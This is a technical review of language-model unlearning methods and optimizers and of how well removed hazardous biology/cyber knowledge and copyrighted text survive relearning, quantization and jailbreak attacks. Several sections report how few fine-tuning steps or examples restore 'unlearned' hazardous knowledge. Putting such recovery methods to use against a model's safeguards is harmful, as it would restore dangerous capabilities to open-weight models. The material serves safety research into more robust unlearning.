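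That one win, for GradDiff on the larger model, looks much like SOUL's big result. AdamW barely forgot anything. Its memorization score was 0.25, against 0.64 for the retrained model, and its utility was still close to the original model's. Sophia forgot far more and lost a good deal of utility. Sophia's clearest loss was with RMU on the smaller model, where it overshot the retrained model on memorization and its utility fell to 0.36, compared with 0.56 for AdamW.

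The number of steps may explain why the size of the forget set matters. Ten epochs on 10 authors contain half as many steps as ten epochs on 20. Choi and colleagues note that NPO converges slowly and that, with 10 authors, AdamW doesn't reach the retrained model's level in the time allowed. Sophia's two largest gains under NPO are also with 10 authors. With 20 authors, AdamW comes within 0.03 of the retrained model. So under NPO, Sophia seems to forget faster than AdamW but not to reach a better final result.

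SOAP is the more interesting result for the case that curvature helps, since it matches or beats both other optimizers in every cell. For each weight matrix, it keeps two running averages of gradient products, one for the rows and one for the columns, and then runs an Adam-like update in coordinates determined by these averages. Like K-FAC, SOAP uses two small matrices in place of one enormous one, which lets it retain interactions between weights that AdamW and Sophia ignore. Choi and colleagues checked this by comparing each optimizer's implied estimate of how gradients vary together against the measured pattern, which is close to the empirical Fisher matrix. SOAP's estimate was nearly as good as any pair of small matrices could achieve, while AdamW's and Sophia's estimates had almost no similarity to the measured pattern.

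They attribute SOAP's success to the geometry of weight matrices and make no claim about the Hessian. Their WMDP experiment, on Zephyr, compares AdamW with SOAP and omits Sophia. Under GradDiff, both optimizers bring accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falls from 58.8% in the original model to 45.3% with AdamW and 50.8% with SOAP. With RMU, the stronger objective for this task, MMLU accuracy is 53.9% with AdamW and 54.8% with SOAP, so here too the choice of optimizer matters less with a better objective.

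## Flatness-seeking unlearning on hazardous knowledge

A model that scores 25% on WMDP, the same as random guessing, may have lost its hazardous knowledge or may only have stopped using it. The difference matters for open-weight models because anyone can train them further. Several experiments show that a little more training restores most of the knowledge. One proposed remedy is to end unlearning in a flat region of the forget loss, where small changes to the weights don't undo the forgetting.

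### How much of the knowledge returns

Relearning tests are hard to interpret because further training can teach the model a fact it had lost. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by using independent facts. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. Deeb and Roger unlearn all the facts, train the unlearned model on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If the model recovers the facts left out of this training, they were still in its weights.

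They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with GradDiff, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. The facts came from twentieth-century history, MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. For each method, they chose an unlearning strength that lowered accuracy on the retain data by at most 5%. They then computed a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

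The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would correspond to an accuracy of 62%, and guessing would give a recovery rate of 36%. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retain data fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the forgotten material.

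The results differed for randomly generated birthdays, which the model had learned in a separate fine-tuning phase. The recovery rate stayed high with RMU but was below 35% with the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training, so these two methods had removed nearly all of that knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of this kind. Still, models also learn TOFU's facts about invented authors through fine-tuning, so forgetting that lasts on TOFU may not last for knowledge from pretraining.

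Probing had given more hopeful results. Li and colleagues found that their linear probes scored near chance, and took this as a sign that CUT does more than hide knowledge. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search jailbroke the original 34-billion-parameter Yi model in under 50 steps but had still not succeeded on the unlearned one after 2,500.

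However, a probe's failure to find knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a probe can only detect information that reaches the activations. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on RMU models that people can still jailbreak. When they retrained the RMU version of Zephyr released by Li and colleagues, it recovered most of its lost accuracy. A likely explanation is that RMU changes only a few early layers. If those layers pass on scrambled activations, a probe in a later layer finds nothing, even though the weights there are unchanged.

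In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how little training it takes to reverse unlearning. They removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B with eight methods and tried eleven attacks on each. Five attacks change only the input, and six tamper with the model's activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy and scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, for five of the methods.

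| | After unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and general ability. Input attacks hardly affected it, but fine-tuning brought its score almost back to the original level. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

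Only TAR (tamper attack resistance) resisted tampering, but it left a model that could barely hold a conversation. Latent adversarial training prepares a model for harmful changes to its activations. It didn't make RMU more resistant to tampering, so robustness to changed activations doesn't guarantee robustness to changed weights.

### Unlearning against an imagined attacker

If changed weights are the threat, unlearning can prepare for them directly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, several of whom had also worked on SOUL, treat relearning as the move of an opponent who may shift the weights by a small vector $\delta$:

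$$\min_\theta \; \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f)\Big] + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

The opponent picks the weight shift within a distance $\rho$ that raises the forget loss the most. The unlearning method looks for weights at which even this shift does little harm. Adversarial training uses the same idea to prepare a classifier for the worst small change to its input. The opponent does not act on the retain loss, because the attacker in this setting only wants to recover the forgotten knowledge.

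Finding the exact worst shift would be a hard problem in itself. SAM approximates the forget loss by a straight slope, for which the worst shift points directly uphill. With $g = \nabla\ell_f(\theta)$, one step of the algorithm is

$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big[\nabla \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda \nabla \ell_r(\theta)\big].$$

At each step, the algorithm computes the forget gradient to find the uphill direction, moves the weights by $\delta$, and computes the forget gradient again there. It then undoes the move and updates the weights using this second gradient and an ordinary gradient of the retain loss.

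A simple example shows why this favours flat regions. Suppose two minima have equally low forget loss, so ordinary training does not favour either, but one has curvature 100 and the other has curvature 1. Shifting the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at the sharp minimum and by 0.005 at the flat one.

Fan and colleagues then expand the loss at the shifted point:

$$\ell_f\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|g\|_2.$$

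Under this approximation, SAM minimizes the forget loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. The derivative of that length is $Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss and $v = g/\|g\|_2$ is the uphill direction. SAM never computes $H$, but its second gradient is approximately $g + \rho Hv$, which is the gradient of the penalized loss. The difference between the two gradients, divided by $\rho$, measures how the loss curves in the uphill direction.

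The penalty discourages steep slopes and high curvature but does not ensure that either disappears. At a stationary point, the forget gradient, $\rho Hv$ and $\lambda$ times the retain gradient sum to zero, which can happen while $Hv$ is still large. Fan and colleagues' conclusion that solving this problem drives $\|Hv\|_2$ toward zero therefore does not follow from the algebra.

The region that SAM protects is also very small. Fan and colleagues use $\rho = 0.01$, which is the length of the whole shift across all 7 billion weights. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the top of the range they searched for unlearning on WMDP, an AdamW step that moves every weight by the full rate has a length of about 0.84, more than 80 times $\rho$. If SAM makes a model resist relearning, either the flatness extends well beyond this region or something else is responsible.

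### Other ways to smooth the forget loss

SAM is one of several techniques that smooth a loss, and Fan and colleagues tried four alternatives with the same unlearning objective.

| Method | What it does to the forget loss |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Minimizes $\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert g\rVert_2$ |
| Curvature regularization | Minimizes $\ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\mu v) - g\rVert_2$ |
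| Randomized smoothing | Minimizes the average of $\ell_f(\theta+\delta)$ over random shifts $\delta$ |
| Weight averaging | Averages the weights from several points in the run |

The gradient penalty is the expansion of SAM written as an explicit term. Curvature regularization penalizes the difference between two gradients. For a small $\mu$, this difference is about $\mu Hv$, so the penalty depends on the curvature and is zero on a perfectly straight slope, however steep.

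Randomized smoothing replaces the worst shift with Gaussian noise, and Fan and colleagues draw three random shifts per step to estimate the average. If each weight's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\big] \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Randomized smoothing therefore discourages curvature everywhere a little, while SAM concentrates on the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest.

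Weight averaging has no explicit curvature term. It relies on the observation that the average of several points along a training run often lies in a flatter region than the last point. The WMDP runs had 125 steps, and averaging started at step 100 and added a new set of weights every five steps. The paper's formula describes averaging within a SAM run, but the paper labels the results as NPO with averaging alone, so this variant may also include SAM.

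### Relearning hazardous biology

The main experiment uses Zephyr and NPO with a retain loss. Fan and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the retain weight and NPO's $\beta$ by grid search, and also searched over the strength of each smoothing method. They then trained each unlearned model on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set for one epoch, or on 20 examples for two or three epochs. The relearning results are averages over five random draws of examples.

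They report forgetting as one minus accuracy. The table converts this to accuracy on the biology questions, so lower is better in every column except MMLU. The MMLU scores were measured after unlearning.

| | MMLU | WMDP before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 2 epochs | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 60% | 63% |
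| + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 37% | 41% |
| + randomized smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 54% | 58% |
| + curvature regularization | 43% | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 41% | 48% |
| + gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
| + weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 39% | 57% |

All five smoothing methods beat plain NPO in every relearning test, and SAM was best or tied for best each time. After relearning on 20 examples for three epochs, accuracy was 22 points lower with SAM than with plain NPO. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this gap, since the two models differ by only two points on MMLU.

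SAM's advantage shrinks when the attacker has more data. Li and colleagues measured 65.5% for the original Zephyr. With that score as the baseline, a single pass over 60 examples restored about 94% of what NPO had removed and about 73% of what NPO with SAM had removed. So SAM makes the knowledge harder to recover, but an attacker can still recover most of it.

Even this attack is small compared with Deeb and Roger's, which used 628 facts and six epochs. They also warn that slow relearning is a poor measure of removal when a method is designed to make fine-tuning harder. SAM-based unlearning is such a method. When they tested another, RepNoise, a wide search over training settings recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did. The SAM results don't rule out the same outcome.

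The models that resisted best were also badly damaged. The original Zephyr scores 58.5% on MMLU, so NPO had already cost about 14 points before any smoothing. RMU preserves far more general knowledge, and SAM helped it much less:

| | MMLU | WMDP before relearning | 20 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
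| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM lowered accuracy after relearning by 8 to 20 points for GradDiff, but by only 3 to 5 points for RMU. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to the fact that it updates only layers 5 to 7 of 32, while relearning can change all of them. Extending SAM's shift to layers 1 to 7 made RMU somewhat more robust, which fits this explanation. Someone who needs a model that still works would probably choose RMU, and would then gain little from SAM.

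The effect is also smaller on MUSE. After relearning on the BBC articles, the score on questions about them was 57.6 with NPO and 54.7 with SAM, compared with 33.1 for the benchmark's retrained model. On the Harry Potter books, the score for reciting the text after relearning was 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it.

The books also show how sensitive the method is to $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.001$, the model recited slightly more after relearning than it did without SAM. With $\rho = 0.1$ it recited less, but its utility score fell from 34.7 to 23.9.

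Fan and colleagues also found that SAM kept WMDP accuracy lower when the later training used unrelated text, such as news stories, arithmetic problems or film reviews. Adversarial prompts undid a good part of the forgetting from plain NPO, but none of it when SAM or randomized smoothing was used. A possible reason is that plain NPO left the first few words of an answer almost as likely as in the original model, whereas smoothing changed them as well.

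### How much of this is curvature

SAM's second gradient contains a Hessian term, so the method uses a little second-order information, but for a different purpose than the Newton step. SAM measures the curvature of the forget loss in one direction and does not invert the Hessian, while the argument for the Newton step concerns the curvature of the *retain* loss. Even if SAM worked perfectly, that would not be evidence that dividing a gradient by a curvature estimate helps.

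The Hessian term may also be small relative to the gradient. If the forget gradient has length 1 and $\rho$ is 0.01, the curvature in the uphill direction must be 100 for $\rho Hv$ to be as large as the gradient. At lower curvature, SAM's update is mostly the ordinary gradient update. The Hessian term matters more when the forget gradient becomes small, as it can with NPO once the model assigns low probability to the old answers.

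Curvature regularization did one point better than SAM on both MMLU and WMDP before relearning, but 2 to 8 points worse in all five relearning tests. If low curvature were what makes a model resist relearning, penalizing curvature directly should have worked at least as well as SAM. Perhaps the slope matters more than the curvature, because the first small step of relearning changes the forget loss in proportion to the slope. But the gradient penalty, which acts on the slope, did no better than curvature regularization.

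Tuning may account for part of the difference. Fan and colleagues searched weights between 1 and 10 for both the gradient penalty and curvature regularization. SAM's expansion corresponds to a gradient penalty with a weight of 0.01, so the penalty they tested was at least a hundred times stronger than the one implicit in SAM. A wider search might change the ranking of the methods.

Another, simpler explanation is that SAM may push the probability of the forgotten answers lower than plain NPO does. These answers are slightly more probable at the shifted point than at the current weights, so NPO scales down its gradient less there and the update toward forgetting is stronger. Multiple-choice accuracy can't reveal this difference because both models already score at chance. To rule this out, a fair control would train plain NPO until its loss on the forget set matches that of the SAM model,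 and only then start relearning.

Fan and colleagues support the link to flatness by plotting the forget-set loss around each model. The loss changes sharply near the plain NPO model and much more gently near the smoothed ones. But each plot covers two random directions out of 7 billion, which will almost certainly miss the gradient that relearning follows. The paper gives no numerical measure of curvature to compare with the relearning scores.

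In this experiment, Fan and colleagues compare the smoothing methods only with each other and with plain unlearning. They include no Newton-type method or K-FAC, so the experiment can't show how SAM compares with methods that estimate more of the Hessian. Lang and colleagues later report that an optimizer mixing first-order and gradient-free steps does better than SAM.

### Sharpness that helps forgetting

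Research on image classifiers casts further doubt on whether a flat forget loss is always the goal. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) studies SAM combined with a classifier version of GradDiff. In ordinary training, SAM is known for memorizing less noise than plain gradient descent. The paper proves for a small two-layer network that SAM keeps this advantage on the retain set but loses it on the forget set, where it fits the forgetting signal about as closely as plain gradient descent does.

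Their theory also predicts that SAM needs less weight on the retain loss, and the experiments agree. When they gradually reduced that weight on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the models trained with plain gradient descent collapsed first. SAM gave better overall scores with most of the unlearning methods they tried, mainly because of higher accuracy on retained and new images. Plain gradient descent often forgot more.

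This led Tang and Khanna to develop *Sharp MinMax*, which uses gradient sizes to find the weights that matter most for the forget set. It deliberately trains these weights toward a sharp region of the forget objective and trains the rest with SAM on the retain set. Tang and Khanna reason that overfitting is useful for removing particular examples because a change that overfits to them affects little else.

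Each model's score is the product of three comparisons with the retrained model, on retained, forgotten and new images. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a standard network averaged 83.8 with the GradDiff-like method, 84.8 with the best SAM variant added, and 87.9 with Sharp MinMax. The improvement was largest for the most strongly memorized images. But the score also rises when a model forgets more than the retrained model does, so part of the gain may come from excessive forgetting.

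Tang and Khanna report that both approaches resist relearning better than plain unlearning. In their account, Sharp MinMax confines the effect of relearning to the sharp part of the model. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the forget loss has to be flat. The conflict is indirect, because they remove individual images from classifiers, whereas Fan and colleagues remove a whole subject from a language model. Still, a method that sharpens the forget objective and one that flattens it both seem to slow relearning, so flatness may not be the reason they work.

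Separation between forgotten and retained knowledge may also explain why some unlearned models resist relearning. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a loss that pulls a model's internal representations of a forget text and its paraphrase together and pushes them away from those of retained texts. With SimNPO alone, 32 steps of fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap to the model before unlearning. The added loss made the knowledge harder to recover, although it contains no term for slope or curvature. Tang and Khanna didn't measure flatness, so the separated models may also have been flatter. Deciding between the two explanations would require testing whether flatness or separation better predicts relearning speed across unlearned models that differ in both.

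## Second-order, first-order and gradient-free optimizers after quantization and relearning

SAM makes forgetting harder to undo by changing the forget loss. Lang and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind SOUL, changed only the optimizer. In their quantization test, forgetting was most fragile with Sophia, the optimizer SOUL uses, and lasted better with several optimizers that use less information than Adam. This is the most direct evidence against second-order unlearning, but it comes from a single experiment, and much of the difference may reflect how far each optimizer moved the weights.

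### Ranking optimizers by the information they use

Lang and colleagues give each optimizer a "grade" according to how much information about the loss it uses to choose a step.

| Optimizer, from highest grade to lowest | Information used |
|---|---|
| Sophia | Gradients and a diagonal curvature estimate |
| Adam | Gradients, rescaled by their recent size |
| 8-bit Adam | The same, in coarser numbers |
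| signAdam (1-bit Adam), signSGD | Only the sign of each weight's averaged or current gradient |
| Gradient-free optimizer | Only values of the loss at nearby points |

A gradient-free optimizer picks $q$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1 and measures the loss $f$ a small distance $\mu$ forward and backward along each one. It then combines the measured slopes into an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat\nabla f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i) - f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i.$$

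A few random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions capture very little of the true gradient, so most of each step is noise. Lang and colleagues use AdaZO, a variant that reduces this noise.

The order of the upper grades is debatable. If Sophia estimates curvature by squaring the gradient it already has, as the appendix of the SOUL paper describes, it uses no information that Adam lacks. The step from Adam to 8-bit Adam may also matter little. Zhong and colleagues found that 8-bit versions of their own optimizers scored within about 0.2 points of the full-precision versions on TOFU's 20-author task, on a 100-point overall scale.

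### Forgetting after 4-bit quantization

In the test that includes Sophia, Lang and colleagues ran NPO on both halves of MUSE with Sophia, Adam, 8-bit Adam and signAdam, then compressed each model to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common quantization method. They describe the four models as similar before compression. Afterwards, the Sophia and Adam models recovered much more of the forgotten text than the signAdam model, and the Sophia model recovered the most.

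The Sophia result appears only in a plot. The appendix tables omit Sophia, and the listed settings don't include its learning rate or constants. The tables give the values below for the other optimizers, all with NPO and on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell shows the score before and after the disturbance. Lower is better for recited text and forget questions, and higher is better for retain questions.

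| | Books: recited text | Books: forget questions | Books: retain questions | News: recited text | News: forget questions | News: retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 | 58.4 → 34.2 | 64.0 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 | 0.9 → 34.0 | 48.2 → 50.0 | 43.4 → 47.0 |
| signAdam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 → 52.5 | 0.7 → 14.4 | 45.6 → 35.3 | 42.3 → 41.4 |
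| signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 | 2.7 → 29.4 | 43.5 → 47.5 | 37.4 → 46.0 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0 → 34.5 | 0 → 23.4 | 54.6 → 49.9 | 5.0 → 29.5 | 43.4 → 46.9 | 43.3 → 45.7 |
| SAM | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 22.5 | 35.2 → 46.0 | 0 → 19.5 | 42.0 → 47.6 | 35.2 → 42.0 |
| Gradient-free | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 | 21.3 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 41.2 → 29.0 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 | 8.9 → 8.4 | 35.9 → 32.0 | 38.9 → 34.0 |

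For recited text, Lang and colleagues explicitly label the second value as the score after quantization. For the questions, they label it "with attack" and don't name the attack. It is very probably quantization too, because they also give this score for the original model, which would not need relearning. The changes also fit their description of quantization, in which the original model loses utility while the unlearned models gain some.

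Optimizers that use less information generally do better, but not in a strict order. With NPO, signSGD resists quantization better than signAdam on the books but much worse on the news articles. After quantization, the gradient-free optimizer has the lowest score on forget questions, except on the books, where the hybrid method scores lower. It doesn't have the lowest score for recited text on either the books or the news articles, although Lang and colleagues describe its forgetting on the books as the strongest by both measures.

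Unlearning was also never as thorough in the gradient-free model as in the others. Before compression, it still reproduced a fifth of the Harry Potter text, while the model trained with Adam reproduced none. After compression, it scored 21.1 on retain questions, compared with 51.0 for the Adam model. Some of its low forget scores therefore reflect a general loss of question-answering ability.

### How far the weights moved

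On the news articles, Adam's compressed model scores 34.0, 50.0 and 47.0, while the compressed original model scores 34.2, 54.4 and 48.2. Rounding has almost turned the unlearned model back into the original, as expected if most weights had moved too little to reach a different 4-bit level. A flat forget loss would then help little, because rounding pulls the weights back toward the original model, and the unlearned model needs to be far enough from it to round to different values.

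*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation for the failure of ordinary fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At 8 bits, where the gaps between levels are much smaller, the scores stayed closer to those of the uncompressed models. With plain gradient ascent, forgetting remained nearly complete even at 4 bits. This method has no retain loss to limit its updates, so it presumably moves the weights farther, but it also damages the model much more.

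A larger change to the weights could explain why signAdam beats Adam. At the same learning rate, signAdam moves the weights farther because it changes every weight by the full learning rate at each step, whereas Adam takes shorter steps when a weight's gradients fluctuate. Before compression, signAdam's retain score on the books was almost 18 points below Adam's, which fits this explanation.

Another explanation, from Lang and colleagues, is that compressing the gradient acts as a "denoiser" that maps disturbed weights onto the same discrete values. But signAdam compresses the *update*, and the weights remain at full precision. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, each step is about 700 times smaller than the 0.007 gap between 4-bit levels in the earlier example, so nothing aligns the weights with those levels.

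The Sophia result is harder to explain. If Sophia ran with the constants printed in the SOUL paper, clipping would turn most of its steps into the same fixed-size sign steps that signAdam takes. The two optimizers would then be nearly identical despite being at opposite ends of the ranking, and curvature couldn't explain why only one resists quantization. The difference may instead come from Sophia running at a lower learning rate.

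It is also possible that curvature shortened Sophia's steps in these runs, so that weights with large forget gradients moved less than they do under signAdam. If those weights hold much of the forgotten text, rounding could restore it more easily, which would be a disadvantage of scaling steps by curvature. Counting the clipped steps for each optimizer and measuring the share of weights that end up at a different 4-bit level could test this.

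Later work hasn't repeated the Sophia test. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) studies compression on MUSE and TOFU but uses AdamW throughout. Choi and colleagues compare Sophia with AdamW on TOFU without compressing the models.

### Relearning books, hazardous biology and invented authors

Lang and colleagues did not include Sophia in any relearning experiment, so these results compare only first-order and gradient-free methods. On the Harry Potter books, they trained each unlearned model for 100 more steps on part of the forget set. The model unlearned with the gradient-free optimizer then had the lowest scores on both recited text and questions, whether the unlearning method was GradDiff or NPO. Randomized smoothing did best among the first-order alternatives to Adam, while signSGD and signAdam beat Adam only occasionally.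 Discarding the size of the gradient thus seems to help much more against quantization than against relearning.

For hazardous biology, they trained Zephyr with RMU or NPO and then ran relearning on 40 examples for an increasing number of epochs. The gradient-free model forgot less than the others at first, but after enough relearning it had the lowest biology accuracy of all the models, including the one trained with their hybrid method.

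This is good evidence that gradient-free training slows relearning, but it isn't clear that the knowledge is gone. The model may have become worse at learning anything. It averaged 41.5 on three tests of reasoning and truthfulness after gradient-free RMU, compared with 53.4 after RMU with Adam and 53.3 for the original model. With NPO, however, the model scored higher after gradient-free training (41.1) than after Adam (33.1), so general damage can't be the whole explanation. Teaching each unlearned model some unrelated new facts would show whether it still learns at a normal rate.

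On TOFU, Lang and colleagues used NPO to make a Llama 2 model forget 20 invented authors. Here too, the gradient-free optimizer produced less forgetting than Adam before relearning, but after relearning its model assigned lower probability to the old answers than Adam's did. They measured forgetting by the probability of those answers and by how much the model's replies overlapped with them. They did not report forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with a retrained one.

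### Alternating Adam with gradient-free steps

The hybrid method tries to combine Adam's thorough forgetting with the durability of gradient-free training. It repeatedly runs Adam for $N$ steps and then the gradient-free optimizer for $N$ steps, always ending with the latter. Lang and colleagues set $N$ to 50 on the news articles and 20 elsewhere. They describe the schedule as a game in which Adam finds a good solution and the gradient-free optimizer moves it to a more robust one.

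With NPO on the books, the hybrid model scored zero on recited text and forget questions both before and after compression, while the SAM model's scores rose to 30.0 and 22.5 after compression. On the news articles, the hybrid model scored 32.0 on forget questions after compression, close to the 33.1 of MUSE's retrained model, while the SAM model scored 47.6. The hybrid method also beat SAM after relearning on hazardous biology and on the books, and on the books it did so whether Lang and colleagues used the forget set or the retain set for relearning.

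Setting $N$ to 5, 20 or 100 made little difference. The ratio of Adam steps to gradient-free steps mattered more. Taking 20 Adam steps for every 10 gradient-free ones weakened the resistance to quantization and relearning, and the opposite ratio slightly weakened the initial forgetting.

The advantage is smaller with GradDiff on the news articles. After compression, the hybrid model's score rises from 9.2 to 19.0 on recited text and from 25.7 to 40.0 on forget questions. signAdam does better on recited text, ending at 11.8. Two of the paper's tables give different figures for the general ability of these GradDiff models, so some of their rows may be mislabeled.

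The hybrid NPO model, which gets perfect scores on the books, also falls close to chance on two general tests. It gets 28.4% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 23.5% on a school science exam, compared with 50.0% and 37.3% for the original model. Guessing gives about 25% on each. Adam's NPO model fell nearly as far, to 31.0% and 27.3%, so most of this loss comes from the unlearning run rather than from the gradient-free steps.

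Lang and colleagues didn't give the optimizers equal training. For unlearning hazardous biology, the baseline, Adam with NPO, took 150 steps at a learning rate of at most $10^{-5}$, while the hybrid method could take up to 400 steps at up to $5\times10^{-5}$. If that rate also applied to the hybrid's 200 Adam steps, those steps could move a weight by as much as 0.01, compared with 0.0015 for the baseline. For unlearning the books, the hybrid had up to 1,000 steps, and its 500 Adam steps could move a weight by 0.025, several times the 4-bit gap in the earlier example.

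These are upper limits, because real steps partly cancel each other out and the chosen checkpoint may come from before the end of the run. Still, Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a higher learning rate makes unlearning more resistant to quantization. Running Adam alone with the hybrid's learning rates, number of steps and choice of checkpoints would show how much the gradient-free steps contribute.

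### Does smoothing explain the result?

On average, a gradient-free optimizer follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, up to a constant factor:

$$f_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[f(\theta+\mu u)\big].$$

Lang and colleagues regard this as the reason for its robustness. As with randomized smoothing, a second-order expansion adds a penalty on the trace of the Hessian. With random directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, it reads

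$$f_\mu(\theta) \approx f(\theta) + \frac{\mu^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Minimizing the smoothed loss therefore favors flat regions. Sophia instead uses curvature to shorten steps along directions of high curvature, which changes the path and speed of training but doesn't move the minima of the loss. Smoothing can move them because it changes the loss itself. If the explanation by Lang and colleagues is right, their results are evidence against scaling steps by curvature, at least in the way Sophia does it, and in favor of penalizing curvature.

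The size of the penalty depends heavily on $\mu$, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose the trace of the Hessian is 1 million. If $\mu = 0.001$ is the length of the whole shift across 7 billion weights, the added term is about $7\times10^{-11}$, which is far too small to matter. If 0.001 is the typical shift of each weight, the term is 0.5, which could matter a great deal.

Randomized smoothing with ordinary gradients partly tests whether smoothing explains the gradient-free optimizer's advantage, because it uses the same kind of smoothed loss without the noisy gradient estimate. With NPO, recitation after compression is lower than with Adam, but only by 14.0 points on the books and 4.5 on the news articles. The gradient-free model scores a further 18.3 points lower on the books and 12.2 lower on the news. With GradDiff, smoothing almost eliminates recitation on the books (0.6, compared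 with 60.5 for Adam) but makes no real difference on the news (25.9, compared with 26.2). Smoothing seems to help in some settings, but it doesn't explain the gradient-free optimizer's whole advantage unless the two methods used very different amounts of noise.

As further support, Lang and colleagues tested whether the gradient-free solution lies in the same region as Adam's. They mixed the weights of two unlearned models,

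$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2,$$

and measured the MUSE scores as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. Between Adam and either sign-based optimizer, the scores stayed stable, which suggests that all three end in the same basin of the loss. Between Adam and the gradient-free optimizer they did not, and Lang and colleagues conclude that it reaches a separate basin.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. On the books, Adam's model recites nothing and the gradient-free model scores 20.7, so the scores must change somewhere on the line between the two models, even if both lie in one broad valley. A barrier, where the loss between the models rises above its value at both ends, would be clear evidence of separate basins, but it wouldn't show that one basin is flatter than the other.

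### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

Lang and colleagues name two optimizers that they didn't test, Muon and Shampoo. Both treat each weight matrix as a unit, and they fit poorly into a ranking by information. Any gradient matrix can be written as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains their strengths, the singular values. Muon averages recent gradients and then makes all these strengths equal:

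$$\Delta W = -\eta\, UV^\top.$$

Shampoo keeps running estimates $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, and steps along $L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$. When the estimates come from a single gradient $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, this step equals $UV^\top$, the same as Muon's. Muon discards the gradient's singular values, much as signSGD discards the magnitudes of its entries, but in this case it takes the same step as Shampoo, which corrects for how gradients vary together. Muon could therefore belong near the top or the bottom of the ranking.

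Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of update on TOFU, using a recent version called KLShampoo. They chose each optimizer's learning rate from the same nine values, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. The 2-author task and the 10- and 20-author tasks described earlier give 18 comparisons with AdamW for each optimizer. Sophia beats AdamW on the overall score in 9 of them, Muon does so in 13, KLShampoo in 14 and SOAP in 17.

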